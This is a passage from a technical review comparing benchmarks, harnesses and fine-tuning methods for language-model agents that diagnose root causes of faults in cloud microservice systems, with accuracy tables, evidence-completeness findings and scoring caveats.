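Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, size explains little of the difference in scores. Qwen3-14B did as well as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-27B, from the next generation, beat both by about 30 points or more on each application, with about a ninth of the larger model's parameters. Size mattered more below 14 billion, at least on OnlineBoutique, where Qwen3-8B scored less than half as much as Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B used 16 of its 20 calls on average and spent nearly half of them repeating earlier requests.

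On OnlineBoutique, the simpler application, the 27-billion-parameter model was also level with GPT-5. On TrainTicket, which has nearly four times as many services, it was ten points behind. If about half of the cases belong to each application, the standard error of a score is roughly 2.4 points, so the ten-point gap is probably real, but the two-point lead on OnlineBoutique could be chance. The true standard errors are somewhat larger because many cases are variants of the same fault. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the frontier models in this comparison.

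The average also depends on the mix of faults. Wang and colleagues classed 391 of the 754 cases as easy to diagnose, 189 as medium and 174 as hard. In the first version's results, the tested models averaged more than 65% on containers that failed to start or crashed, where Kubernetes often identifies the problem in its event messages. They averaged less than 36% on slow services and on requests that Kubernetes refused because of a quota or permission. A fixed program could recognize many of the faults in the first group from the event text, so the harder groups are a better guide to what a language model would add.

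### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right fault by guessing. To detect this, Wang and colleagues listed the facts that a sound diagnosis of each case must establish, 3.3 per case on average, and allowed alternatives where other evidence would also suffice. They checked which of those facts each agent had retrieved. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right answer in 76% of OnlineBoutique cases but collected all the necessary evidence in 38%. For GPT-5 on TrainTicket, the figures were 68% and 15%.

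A later revision of the benchmark, which adds GLM-5.1 as an eleventh model, reports a smaller gap between accuracy and evidence scores. GPT-5's evidence score on OnlineBoutique rises from 21% to 39% while its average number of steps stays at 5.56, which suggests that the researchers rescored the same runs by a more generous standard. In a test on about half the cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B averaged 70% for accuracy and 62% for complete evidence on OnlineBoutique, and 58% and 40% on TrainTicket. The earlier drop from 76% to 38% now looks overstated, but a gap remains. Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to agents that stop too early, rather than to mistakes in the lists of facts.

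Three of their examples show what goes missing:

- In OnlineBoutique, the shipping service was looking for pods with the label "shipping_service" and found none. The agent correctly reported a label mismatch, but it never looked up the pods' actual label, "shippingservice".
- In TrainTicket, the login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent saw the refused connections and correctly reported a wrong port. It never checked which port the database used, which was 3306.
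- In another OnlineBoutique case, the product catalogue's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the code without opening the code, which contained a three-second pause.

In the first two cases, the inference was reasonable, and an engineer might have made it too. But the agent skipped the facts needed for a repair. An agent that knows the port is wrong still has to find out that 3306 is right before it can correct the setting. In the third case, a rollback could fix the fault without anyone reading the code, if the previous version was sound.

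The weaker small models have the opposite problem. Qwen3-14B collected complete evidence in 45% of OnlineBoutique cases, more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but named the right fault in only 41%. In the first version, the same model chose relevant tools about as often as GPT-4o, but only 34% of its answers were correct, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could find the relevant evidence but struggled to interpret it. More tool calls would not help much with interpretation.

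With a stronger model, the choice of harness greatly affected how complete the evidence was. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in both ReAct and OpenAI's Codex, with the same diagnostic tools and up to 50 calls. On TrainTicket, the share of cases with complete evidence was 38% in ReAct and 81% in Codex, and accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. Codex used about 60% more tokens. The comparison did not include a small model.

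### Giving the agent past incidents

Engineers usually draw on earlier outages when they diagnose a new one. In the first version of Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues put three past investigations into the prompt, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 34% to 71%, above GPT-5's 67% without examples. They concluded that examples could make up for a small model's size.

The result is weaker than it looks because the three examples came from the same fault category as the incident under investigation. An operator facing a new incident doesn't know its category yet, so the choice of examples revealed part of the answer.

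The later version fixes this by choosing examples that match the reported symptom, taken from GPT-5's successful investigations of other cases. The gains are much smaller. Across the three models tested, accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Qwen3-14B was not among the three, so it has no corrected figure. Wang and colleagues suggest that similar symptoms can have different causes, so an example may lead the agent to skip a check it needs.

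They also condensed the past investigations into written procedures, much like runbooks. With these procedures, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, the small model in the test, fell from 70% to 63% on OnlineBoutique, while the other two models improved. In both experiments, the past cases included every type of fault in the test, so the results provide little evidence about faults that an operator has never seen.

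### What a recording leaves out

Recorded incidents can only test faults whose evidence was captured. Wang and colleagues kept a case only if every fact needed for the diagnosis was available through the tools, and each Cloud-OpsBench snapshot covers only the time between the last healthy check and the confirmed fault. Such a snapshot can't capture a memory leak that takes a week to cause trouble, or a failure that makes sense only when compared with last month's traffic. In a real incident, the data may not contain the answer, so a good agent should sometimes report that it cannot identify the cause.

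The saved replies also limit which queries an agent can use. If an agent makes a valid request that nobody anticipated, Cloud-OpsBench returns a notice that the query is unsupported. A live cluster would have returned a result, so the benchmark may put an agent with an unusual but sensible approach at a disadvantage.

Each ITBench-AA task is an incident with at least one true cause, and each Cloud-OpsBench case has a single verified fault. Neither benchmark includes a healthy system, so an agent that would invent a cause for one loses no points. This is a serious gap for an agent that will run without supervision, given the false alarms in AIOpsLab's fault-free problems. Cloud-OpsBench also lacks incidents with several unrelated faults at once, although ITBench-AA's scoring rule allows for more than one cause.

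The largest omission from a recorded incident is the agent's ability to act on the system. On a live system, an agent that suspects a bad release can roll it back and watch the error rate to test the diagnosis. With a recording, it has to choose between possible causes using only the saved evidence, which makes some cases harder than they would be in practice. A recording is easier in other ways, since the incident does not get worse while the agent reads. On a live shop, customers would be losing orders throughout Gemma's 58 turns.

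## How much depends on the program around the model

Most researchers who publish a diagnosis agent test it on one to three systems against a few competing methods, so we can't tell from their scores whether a good harness makes up for a weaker model. Bi and colleagues ran three simple harnesses, five published agents and seven methods without a language model on the same 90 incidents. None of the six models they used is small, so evidence on small models has to come from other studies.

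### Ninety incidents and three families of method

The 90 incidents form a set called RCAtlas. Bi and colleagues screened 542 of the 2,359 cases released in eight public datasets and found 348 usable. They most often rejected a case because the system was already unhealthy before the fault or because the fault left no evidence in the telemetry. They drew the 90 incidents from the usable cases. The root cause is a service in 59 incidents, a pod in 20 and a node in 11. They also deleted the traces of the fault-injection software, which had lowered some models' scores in ITBench-AA.

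Each method gets the time of the incident, an earlier period for comparison, a list of components and the telemetry. It returns a ranked list of suspects, and the main score is the share of cases in which the first suspect is a true cause. A random ranking scores 5.5%.

The three simple harnesses, one-shot, the SQL agent and Codex, don't prescribe the model's steps. One-shot calls the model once, on evidence that a program has prepared. The program keeps up to 120 metrics that moved far from their earlier level, and groups similar log lines with a count for each period. The SQL agent queries a database in a loop and averaged 27 model calls per case. Codex averaged only 8.5, because one script can compare every component at once.

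In the published agents, the program handles more of the investigation. FoA matches the incident to a written procedure and follows its steps. RCA-Agent has a controller that plans and an executor that writes the code. RCAgent adds expert sub-agents, and mABC uses several role-playing agents that vote. In DecompRCA, the program picks up to 15 suspects and the model only reorders them.

| Method | Family | First answer correct |
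|---|---|---|
| Codex | Simple harness | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | Simple harness | 72.8% |
| One-shot | Simple harness | 65.3% |
| FoA | Published agent | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | Published agent | 49.3% |
| RCA-Agent | Published agent | 43.3% |
| NSigma | Best method without a language model | 38.9% |
| DecompRCA | Published agent | 28.5% |
| mABC | Published agent | 15.6% |
| RCD | Worst method without a language model | 5.9% |

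The scores for language models are averages over three mid-tier models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, except that Codex did not run with Haiku and mABC did not run with DeepSeek. On the two models that both Codex and the SQL agent ran on, Codex leads by only 3.5 points. There is stronger evidence that both outperform the published agents, since each beat the best published agent by 14 to 24 points on every model it ran on. One-shot leads the best published agent by six points on Luna, which could be chance.

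### How a procedure can miss the decisive log line

Bi and colleagues examined how each method, running on Luna, handled the earlier example in which cart could not reach inventory. Cart's log filled with refused connections, but inventory raised no errors because it had stopped receiving requests.

One-shot's program put the log line and both counts into the prompt, and the model named inventory in all three runs. The SQL agent saw that cart was failing, searched its logs for errors and found the refused connections. It then checked inventory's traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and submitted inventory as its answer after 31 queries. Codex reached the same answer in seven commands.

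FoA never read the log line because it labeled the incident a "microservice incident", which matched a general procedure with no step for reading logs. It settled on cart in the first round. mABC followed the chain of calls down from the alert and stopped at cart, because a service that receives no calls doesn't appear in the chain. NSigma looks for metrics that rise, so it ranked inventory's collapsing request count 372nd out of 373.

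The comparison is somewhat unfair to FoA, which was designed to choose a procedure based on the fault type stated in the alert. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would give away part of the answer. They also had to rebuild FoA from its paper and write its 12 procedures themselves, and only four of those procedures read logs. Luna ended up with the general procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. FoA still tied with Codex on the 17 cases that had all four kinds of telemetry.

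To see whether the case was typical, Bi and colleagues counted the share of model calls that each program makes at fixed points, whatever the model decides. The share is zero for the simple harnesses and ranges from at least 10% (mABC) to 100% (DecompRCA) for the published agents. But among the published agents, a lower share doesn't go with higher accuracy. RCA-Agent prescribes 29% of its calls and FoA 51%, yet FoA scores higher. The fixed steps may therefore be only part of the reason these agents do worse. Bi and colleagues didn't test this directly by removing the fixed steps from one agent and changing nothing else.

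### What a stronger model still adds

The next table gives first-answer accuracy for all six models. The index is the Artificial Analysis measure of general ability.

| Model | Index | One-shot | SQL agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.9 | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.1 | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46.3 | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
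| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.8 | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.4 | 82.2% | not run | 86.7% |

Excluding MiMo, the models fall into two tiers with the simple harnesses. Luna and Haiku score 60–71%, while DeepSeek, Sol and Astra score 74–87%, so choosing the best simple harness did not make up for a weaker model. However, a poor harness can make a strong model score below a weaker one. DeepSeek's best score in a published agent was 63.3%, which Luna beat with the SQL agent.

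MiMo's general index score is in the range of the stronger tier, but its diagnosis accuracy is in the range of the weaker one. This is partly because it finished only 69 to 86 of the 90 cases, depending on the harness, and unfinished cases count as wrong. In one-shot runs, it took an average of 17 minutes per case. A small model's general index score may therefore not reliably predict its diagnosis score.

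Bi and colleagues point out that all six models date from 2026, whereas many published agents were designed for weaker models. Their ranking of harnesses may not hold for weaker models.

### Repeated runs and longer reasoning

A single accuracy figure combines how many cases a model can solve at all with how regularly it solves them. Bi and colleagues separated the two by running Luna and Sol three times on every case. They measured the share of cases solved in at least one run (A) and the share solved in some runs but not all (U), so A − U is the share solved in all three runs.

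With either the SQL agent or Codex, Luna solved about 85% of cases at least once, but only about half of all cases in all three runs. Switching to Sol raised the share solved at least once (A) by only 2 to 7 points, but cut the share solved in some runs and not others (U) from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model's main advantage was therefore consistency. Luna's three runs in Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a single run of a weaker model is a poor basis for comparing harnesses.

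On Luna, switching the harness from one-shot to the SQL agent or Codex raised the share of cases solved at least once by 10 or 11 percentage points, but the results were similarly irregular. One-shot failed every attempt on 26% of the cases, presumably in part because its prompt sometimes lacked the evidence needed.

Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act or answer. Raising it from medium raised Luna's and Sol's scores by 2 to 4 points in the SQL agent and Codex, but the runs took 1.5 to 4 times as long. With the SQL agent, Luna made 54 tool requests per case at maximum effort instead of 31, but the extra queries seldom changed its answer. Switching from Luna to Sol at medium effort raised the score by 14 to 18 points with fewer queries. Luna and Sol are proprietary, and a small model might respond differently.

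### Three harnesses that add structure

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpsHarness, which keeps the general coding agent and adds knowledge of the particular system. It starts with general advice on diagnosis and an automatic survey of the system's data. After each incident, an engineer marks the diagnosis right or wrong and supplies the actual cause. A language model then compares successful and failed investigations and proposes changes to the stored workflows, rules and tools. A proposed change must improve accuracy or reduce cost on the incidents it came from, without making either much worse, and must not worsen results on a separate set of past incidents.

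Huang and colleagues let the system learn from the earliest 80% of cases in two public benchmarks, OpenRCA and RCAEval, and tested it on the rest. An answer counts as correct only if every requested element is right. The bare agent is Claude Code for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex for the other models.

| Model | Class | Bare agent | OpsHarness before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
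| GPT-5.5 | Frontier model | 51.2% | 52.8% | 66.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Large open model | 46.2% | 51.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 26.8% | 37.8% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Large open model | 20.3% | 31.6% | 48.4% |

Training the harness raised the average score from 36.1% for the bare agent to 59.0%. The weaker models gained most, and Sonnet with a trained harness scored higher than GPT-5.5 without one. When both models used the trained harness, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek-V4 shrank from 31 percentage points to 18.

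Learning raised average accuracy only when proposals were tested on past incidents. In a separate run over the learning cases, Huang and colleagues dropped this test, and average accuracy ended at 33%, below the 43% of a harness that learned nothing. With the test, it reached 83%. DeepSeek-V4 had the largest drop without the test, from a peak of 40% to zero. In one cycle, after missing several network faults, the model proposed giving network anomalies more weight, and the harness then misdiagnosed processor and memory faults as network faults. Engineers supply the correct answers, so a system with no operator would need another source for them.

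*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that leaves all the work of finding evidence to fixed code. The code compares each metric with its behaviour over the whole day and scans the traces and logs. It writes an evidence card for each abnormal component and type of resource, with the time the trouble began and some possible causes. If several pods on one node slow down together, it adds a card for the node. The model reads the cards and can look up details through a few read-only tools, but it never runs code. The researchers have to describe each new system's data and layout by hand.

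On all 335 OpenRCA cases, EviRCA answered 43.9% correctly with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, and 40.6% with the proprietary Qwen3.7-Plus. RCA-Agent answered about 13% correctly with either model and used 15 to 26 times as many tokens with DeepSeek. EviRCA's cards also limit what the model can find. In one OpenRCA system, the true component had no card in 90% of the failed network cases. But across all failures with a single fault, the true component lacked a card in only 22.5%, and in most of the others the model misjudged evidence it had.

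Wang, Qin and colleagues didn't compare EviRCA with a bare coding agent, and results from other papers can't replace that comparison. On OpenRCA, Huang and colleagues measured 28% for RCA-Agent with DeepSeek-V4. Wang, Qin and colleagues got about 13% for the same agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro, if the three systems are weighted equally, as Huang and colleagues weighted them. This twofold difference in the baseline makes it hard to compare the new designs across papers.

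RIVA deals with tools that return wrong or empty results without reporting an error. An agent that asks for the checkout service's logs and gets an empty reply may conclude that the service is healthy. RIVA has one agent that decides what to verify and another that devises and runs the checks. It accepts a conclusion only after two different checks on the same point, such as fetching a log through Kubernetes and then reading the file directly.

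All of *RIVA*'s results come from gpt-oss-120b, a borderline case of a small model. With working tools, a ReAct agent succeeded in 28.0% of runs on AIOpsLab's detection, localization and analysis tasks, and RIVA succeeded in 43.8%. When the log or metrics tool returned nothing, ReAct averaged 27.3% and RIVA 50.0%. RIVA's overall score was higher with broken tools than with working ones, which suggests considerable noise, though its localization score fell from 40% to 20%.

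The division of labour between two agents doesn't seem to explain most of the gain with sound tools, although the researchers say it does. The same two agents scored only 27.7% when one check was enough. When three checks were required, they scored zero, because AIOpsLab doesn't offer enough different ways to check the same thing and the agents searched until they ran out of steps.

### Do the findings conflict?

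The differences between these results mostly come from the kind of structure each program imposes. FoA's program chooses the steps, and the model can't leave a procedure that doesn't suit the incident. OpsHarness offers workflows to the model, which picks one and still writes its own analysis. Bi and colleagues suggest this kind of optional guidance as the next step. RIVA has a fixed rule for how much checking a conclusion needs, but the model chooses the checks. Such a rule can still be too rigid, since requiring three checks stopped the agents from answering at all.

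EviRCA is harder to reconcile with Bi and colleagues' results. Its approach resembles the one-shot harness, the weakest of their simple harnesses. They left EviRCA out because it requires manual work for each system. It is still unclear whether EviRCA's cards and look-up tools would beat a coding agent with access to all the data.

Some evidence also suggests that weaker models need more structure. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4 did better on OpenRCA in RCA-Agent (28.0%) than in bare Codex (20.2%), while GPT-5.5 did much better in Codex. But on RCAEval, RCA-Agent scored only 1.9% with either model, so a design that suits one benchmark may not work on another. Guidance doesn't always help a small model either. Written procedures lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on one of Cloud-OpsBench's two applications.

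### Harnesses for the smallest models

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) tested models of 3, 4 and 32 billion parameters alongside larger open ones. A program first turned the telemetry into alerts. The model then either received a full map of the system and answered in one call, explored the map with tools in a ReAct loop, or wrote a plan and carried it out. The table shows how often the model's first suspect was the right component in one of the two test systems, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

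| Model | Class | One call | ReAct | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Small model | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Small model | 31% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Small model | 36% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Large open model | 35% | 36% | 31% |

With one call over prepared alerts, the 4-billion-parameter model came within five points of models many times its size. Its score fell sharply with planning, mainly because 87% of its planning runs across both systems ended in an error, such as reaching the step limit. With ReAct, it explored the map in only 23% of runs and otherwise answered from the alerts, so its ReAct score doesn't show that it investigated well. The second system was much harder, and no model got the first suspect right in more than 11% of runs on it. These are older models, and newer ones of the same size may handle long loops better.

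For newer small models, the closest comparison of harnesses covers general command-line work, such as configuring systems and managing services. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran two 9-billion-parameter models and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 in four harnesses on 100 tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 25.0% in its worst harness and 43.1% in its best, which was designed for small models. Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of the same model, ranged from 47.1% to 57.7%. GLM-5.2 ranged from 72.8% to 84.2%, so even its lowest score was 15 points above the highest score of either small model. GLM-5.2 did best in the harness where Tmax-9B did worst, so a ranking of harnesses based on large models may mislead someone choosing one for a small model.

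A harness can also run a small model many times. Tmax-9B solved 84% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts, more than GLM-5.2 solved on an average single attempt. But the harness still has to identify an attempt that worked. Choosing at random from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B gave a correct result 42% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly from them 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time, while perfect selection would have reached 85%. A harness that relies on repeated attempts by a small model therefore needs a way to check the result from outside the model, such as a test payment in the online shop.

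## Training small models to diagnose faults

Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B have the same size and design, so Tmax-9B's higher scores on command-line work come from fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model's weights using examples or rewards from one kind of task. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to diagnose incidents better. They also changed the text the model reads, and on average that change contributed slightly more to the gain than fine-tuning did.

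### OpenRCA and its scoring rule

Most tests of trained diagnosis models use *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 335 recorded failures from three systems: 51 from Telecom, a telecommunications database; 136 from Bank, a banking system; and 148 from Market, an online shop. The records come from an annual competition in automated operations. Three engineers removed those in which the telemetry was missing or did not support the recorded cause. Xu and colleagues describe all three systems as real-world, but according to Lee and colleagues, the faults in Bank were injected.

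Each question gives a half-hour window and the number of failures in it. It asks for the component, the reason for the failure, the time it began, or any combination of these. The prompt lists every possible component and reason. A time is correct if it is within a minute of the true one. The main measure is exact match, the share of questions for which every requested element is right.

Exact-match scoring makes questions with more elements much harder. An agent that got each element right 70% of the time, independently of the others, would score 70% on questions with one element, 49% with two and 34% with three. In Xu and colleagues' tests with 2024 models, the best agent scored 11.34% overall, and no model answered any three-element question correctly.

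### Untrained models on identical prompts

Lee and colleagues first gave five untrained models the same prompts for all three systems. A program from OpsAgent, an earlier diagnosis system, wrote the prompts by picking out unusual metrics, logs and traces and describing them in text.

| Model | Class | Exact match | Cost per 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier model | 10.6% | $28.50 |
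| Claude Opus 5 | Frontier model | 10.5% | $42.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b | Small models | 3.7–3.9% | $0.20–0.40 |

The frontier models were right nearly three times as often as the small ones, but they still failed on about nine questions in ten. Among the small models, size made almost no difference. EviRCA scored about four times as high on OpenRCA with a large open model and differently prepared evidence, so the prompts probably lowered all five models' scores.

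### Signals that look abnormal every day

To find out what was wrong with the prompts, Lee and colleagues examined those for Bank. OpsAgent's program gives each metric an anomaly score:

score = |value − mean| ÷ standard deviation

A metric goes into the prompt if its score exceeds 3. The mean and standard deviation come from only a few minutes of data before the incident window, which is too short for some metrics. For example, Bank's web servers, Tomcat01 to Tomcat04, run on Java, which regularly frees unused memory, so their memory use rises and falls in a five-minute cycle.

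Suppose memory use normally swings between 400 and 900 MB, with a mean of 650 and a standard deviation of 150. If the comparison period contains only readings near 500, with a standard deviation of 30, a routine peak of 900 scores (900 − 500) ÷ 30, or 13.3. The same peak scores (900 − 650) ÷ 150, or 1.7, against the long-run mean and standard deviation, so it stays out of the prompt.

On Tomcat01, the real memory metric crossed the threshold in 97% of fault-free ten-minute windows. When Lee and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation over the whole fault-free period, that share fell to 4%. Cache memory crossed the threshold in only 17 windows over ten days, 13 of them during incidents. It was a much better sign of an incident than real memory, but the prompt presented both metrics in the same way.

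Logs and traces have similar problems. The program keeps log lines that contain words such as "failure", so it keeps the "Allocation Failure" lines that Java writes during routine garbage collection. It also calculates its limit for slow calls from the calls in the incident window itself, so some calls exceed the limit in every window.

The faulty component was among the suspects in 99% of Bank's incident windows but had the highest anomaly score in only 8%. Bank has 14 possible components, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

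### How the model chose its answers

Lee and colleagues then ran Qwen3-4B eight times on each of the 80 Bank incidents that they had set aside for training. Claude Opus 5 labelled each of the 640 transcripts twice, with a third judgment where the two disagreed, and the researchers reviewed the final labels. In every run, the model looked at two or more components and considered how the fault might have spread. It then often gave an answer that didn't follow from this analysis:

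- In 76% of runs, it justified its choice by a large anomaly score.
- In 68%, its answer departed from its own conclusion about how the fault had spread.
- In 66%, it credited its chosen component with a signal that belonged to another.

In one incident, the fault was in a component called IG02. The model detected disk trouble there and raised the possibility that the problem had started upstream of the Tomcat servers. It then named Tomcat01 as the faulty component because of that server's high memory use and memory-clearing messages, both of which were routine. In another run, it attributed a memory reading from IG01 to Tomcat01 and again named Tomcat01, but the fault was in a third component.

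The percentages cover all 640 runs, including those with correct answers. These habits were common, but the percentages don't measure how much they lowered accuracy. The percentages also come from one model on one system, while Riddell and colleagues catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure across six models.

Lee and colleagues added to the prompt a worked example in which DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, reasoned to the correct cause of a different incident.

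| Worked example | First answer correct | Answer repeats the example's component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Same faulty component, names shown | 56% | 56% |
| Same faulty component, names hidden | 21% | – |
| Different faulty component, names shown | 9% | 44% |

The example helped mostly because it revealed the answer. When the names were hidden, the example raised accuracy by only five points, and an example with a different cause made the model perform worse than it did with no example. The same-category examples in the first version of Cloud-OpsBench had a similar flaw.

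### Adding the normal firing rate

The first remedy changes the prompt. Lee and colleagues call it Historical Frequency Profiling, and it works as follows:

1. A program takes all the time outside the incident windows, leaves a five-minute margin around each, and divides the rest into ten-minute windows.
2. It computes each metric's mean and standard deviation over this whole fault-free period.
3. It counts how often each signal fires when nothing is wrong. A metric fires when its score exceeds 3, and a log message fires when it appears at all.
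4. During an incident, it writes this rate beside each signal that fires, along with the time a metric first crossed the threshold.
5. It lists the suspects in order of their rarest metric, with the rarest first.

The rate is a simple fraction:

normal firing rate = fault-free windows in which the signal fires ÷ all fault-free windows

A metric that fired in 5 of Bank's 1,269 fault-free windows would have a rate of 0.39%. Traces have no such rate, so the prompt compares each service's response time with its normal average. The program requires the times of past incidents but not their causes.

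With the new order, the first suspect was the faulty component in two thirds of Bank's incidents. Lee and colleagues also tested a program that returns the first suspect without using a language model. Its exact-match score was 7.1% on Bank and zero on the other systems, because most questions also require the fault type or the time. On Market, it almost never named the right component either.

The language model gained much more from the new prompt. Untrained Qwen3-4B's average score across the three OpenRCA systems rose from about 4% to 20%. The time element improved most because the prompt now includes when each suspect's rarest metric first fired.

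### Training on the point where answers split

Even with the better prompt, the untrained model often had the right evidence but chose the wrong cause. One example comes from AIOps 2025, a set of faults injected into a demonstration shop on Kubernetes. A node failed at 18:11, and its available memory became abnormal in the same minute. The frontend logged two failed orders, but its response time was normal. Untrained Qwen3-4B mentioned the node in seven of its eight responses but chose it as the cause in only one.

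Earlier training methods adjust the whole response, including the investigation that the model can already do. Lee and colleagues trained only the part in which it settles on an answer. They built their training data from the model's own responses:

1. Qwen3-4B diagnoses each training incident many times, 32 times for the OpenRCA systems.
2. A program cuts each response off at 30%, 45% and 60% of its length. Claude Opus 5 discards any opening that has already settled on an answer or contains invented facts.
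3. From each remaining opening, Qwen3-4B writes 16 continuations.
4. If some continuations are right and others wrong, each right one forms a pair with a wrong one. Lee and colleagues call such an opening a decision fork.
5. If all 16 are wrong, the model gets a hint, such as the component that holds the evidence, and tries again. If that fails, it gets the answer itself. A correct continuation then forms a pair with one of the original wrong ones, and the hint does not appear in the training data.
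6. Further pairs match more complete answers with less complete ones, for example the right component and fault type against the right component alone.
7. Claude Opus 5 checks each preferred continuation twice against the original evidence and rejects the pair if either check finds an error.

The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It raises the probability of the better continuation relative to the worse one, compared with the probabilities that the original model gave them. For one pair, the quantity to minimize is:

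loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(better | x) ÷ P₀(better | x)) − log(P(worse | x) ÷ P₀(worse | x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt plus the shared opening, P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the original.

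Before training, P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the model becomes twice as likely to write the better continuation and half as likely to write the worse one, the bracket equals log 2 + log 2, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626. Because x appears only as a condition, the loss does not directly train the model to reproduce the opening. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed.

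On Bank, exact match was 33.0% with the better prompt and the decision forks. Adding the hinted pairs raised it to 47.1%, and the partial-answer pairs raised it to 48.7%. The hinted pairs probably helped so much because they cover incidents the model never diagnosed correctly unaided. In the AIOps 2025 case, the trained model chose the failed node in all eight responses.

### Scores within the same system

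Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of each system's incidents to training and 40% to evaluation, and trained a separate adapter for each system. The table gives exact-match scores, with the number of evaluation incidents in brackets. Xu and colleagues developed RCA-Agent alongside OpenRCA.

| Method | Telecom (21) | Bank (56) | Market (60) | AIOps 2025 (159) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, old prompt | 6.5% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
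| Qwen3-4B in ReAct | 3.0% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| RCA-Agent with GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| RCA-Agent with Solar Pro 4 | 4.8% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| OpsAgent, trained 14B model | 30.0% | 18.5% | 11.9% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, new prompt and training | 39.3% | 48.7% | 11.9% | 21.1% |

The trained 4B model's 30-point lead over OpsAgent on Bank is too large to be chance, even with only 56 incidents. The standard errors are roughly 6.7 points for the 4B model and 5.2 for OpsAgent, so the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points. The nine-point lead on Telecom could easily be chance, because it comes from only 21 incidents.

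The trained model answered most of the questions in Market incorrectly. Nearly half of them involve two faults, and it got 9.7% of those right, while no other method got more than 4.0%. On questions with one fault, OpsAgent did better, with 17.6% correct against the trained model's 13.6%.

The random split makes the task easier than diagnosing faults on a new system. Bank's 80 training incidents involve the same 14 components and eight fault types as its evaluation incidents, with an average of nearly six training incidents per component. The model could have learned which components tend to fail and how each fault looks on this system. An operator with a well-labelled incident history could use the same kinds of patterns, but Bank's 48.7% is a poor guide to performance on a system without one.

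Lee and colleagues computed the normal firing rates from fault-free periods before and after each incident, but an agent in production would have only the data from before. They did not test rates computed from the earlier data alone.

### Whether a frontier model would still do better

The trained model averaged 33% across the three OpenRCA systems, about three times the frontier models' 10.5% and 10.6%. But those frontier scores come from the old prompt, and Lee and colleagues gave the new one only to Qwen3 models and Gemma 4 E4B. Even untrained Qwen3-4B scored about twice as high with the new prompt as the frontier models did with the old one, so the prompt could account for most of the apparent advantage.

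A frontier model would probably benefit from the new prompt too. With that prompt and no training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 26%, six points more than the 4-billion-parameter version, so a more capable model can make better use of the same evidence.

EviRCA can be compared indirectly with the trained 4B model because its program also judges each metric against a longer period, the whole day. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it answered 43.9% of all 335 OpenRCA questions correctly. The trained 4B model answered about 31% of its 137 evaluation questions correctly if each incident counts equally, and those questions have nearly the same mix of systems as the full set. The 13-point gap is only approximate because the incidents and harnesses differ, but it suggests that a much larger model with well-prepared evidence has an advantage over a trained 4B model.

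### Transfer to unseen systems

To test transfer, Lee and colleagues applied the adapter trained on Bank to four other datasets without further training. They computed new firing rates for each system, since those need no labelled causes. They compared the results with those of FoundRoot, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to rank faulty components from metrics. Neither model had trained on any of the four datasets.

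| Dataset | Incidents | Component, FoundRoot | Component, 4B model | Exact match, FoundRoot | Exact match, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DejaVu-A | 63 | 41.3% | 44.2% | 1.6% | 10.7% |
| DejaVu-B | 90 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Eadro-SN | 10 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| GAIA | 255 | 88.6% | 68.6% | – | – |

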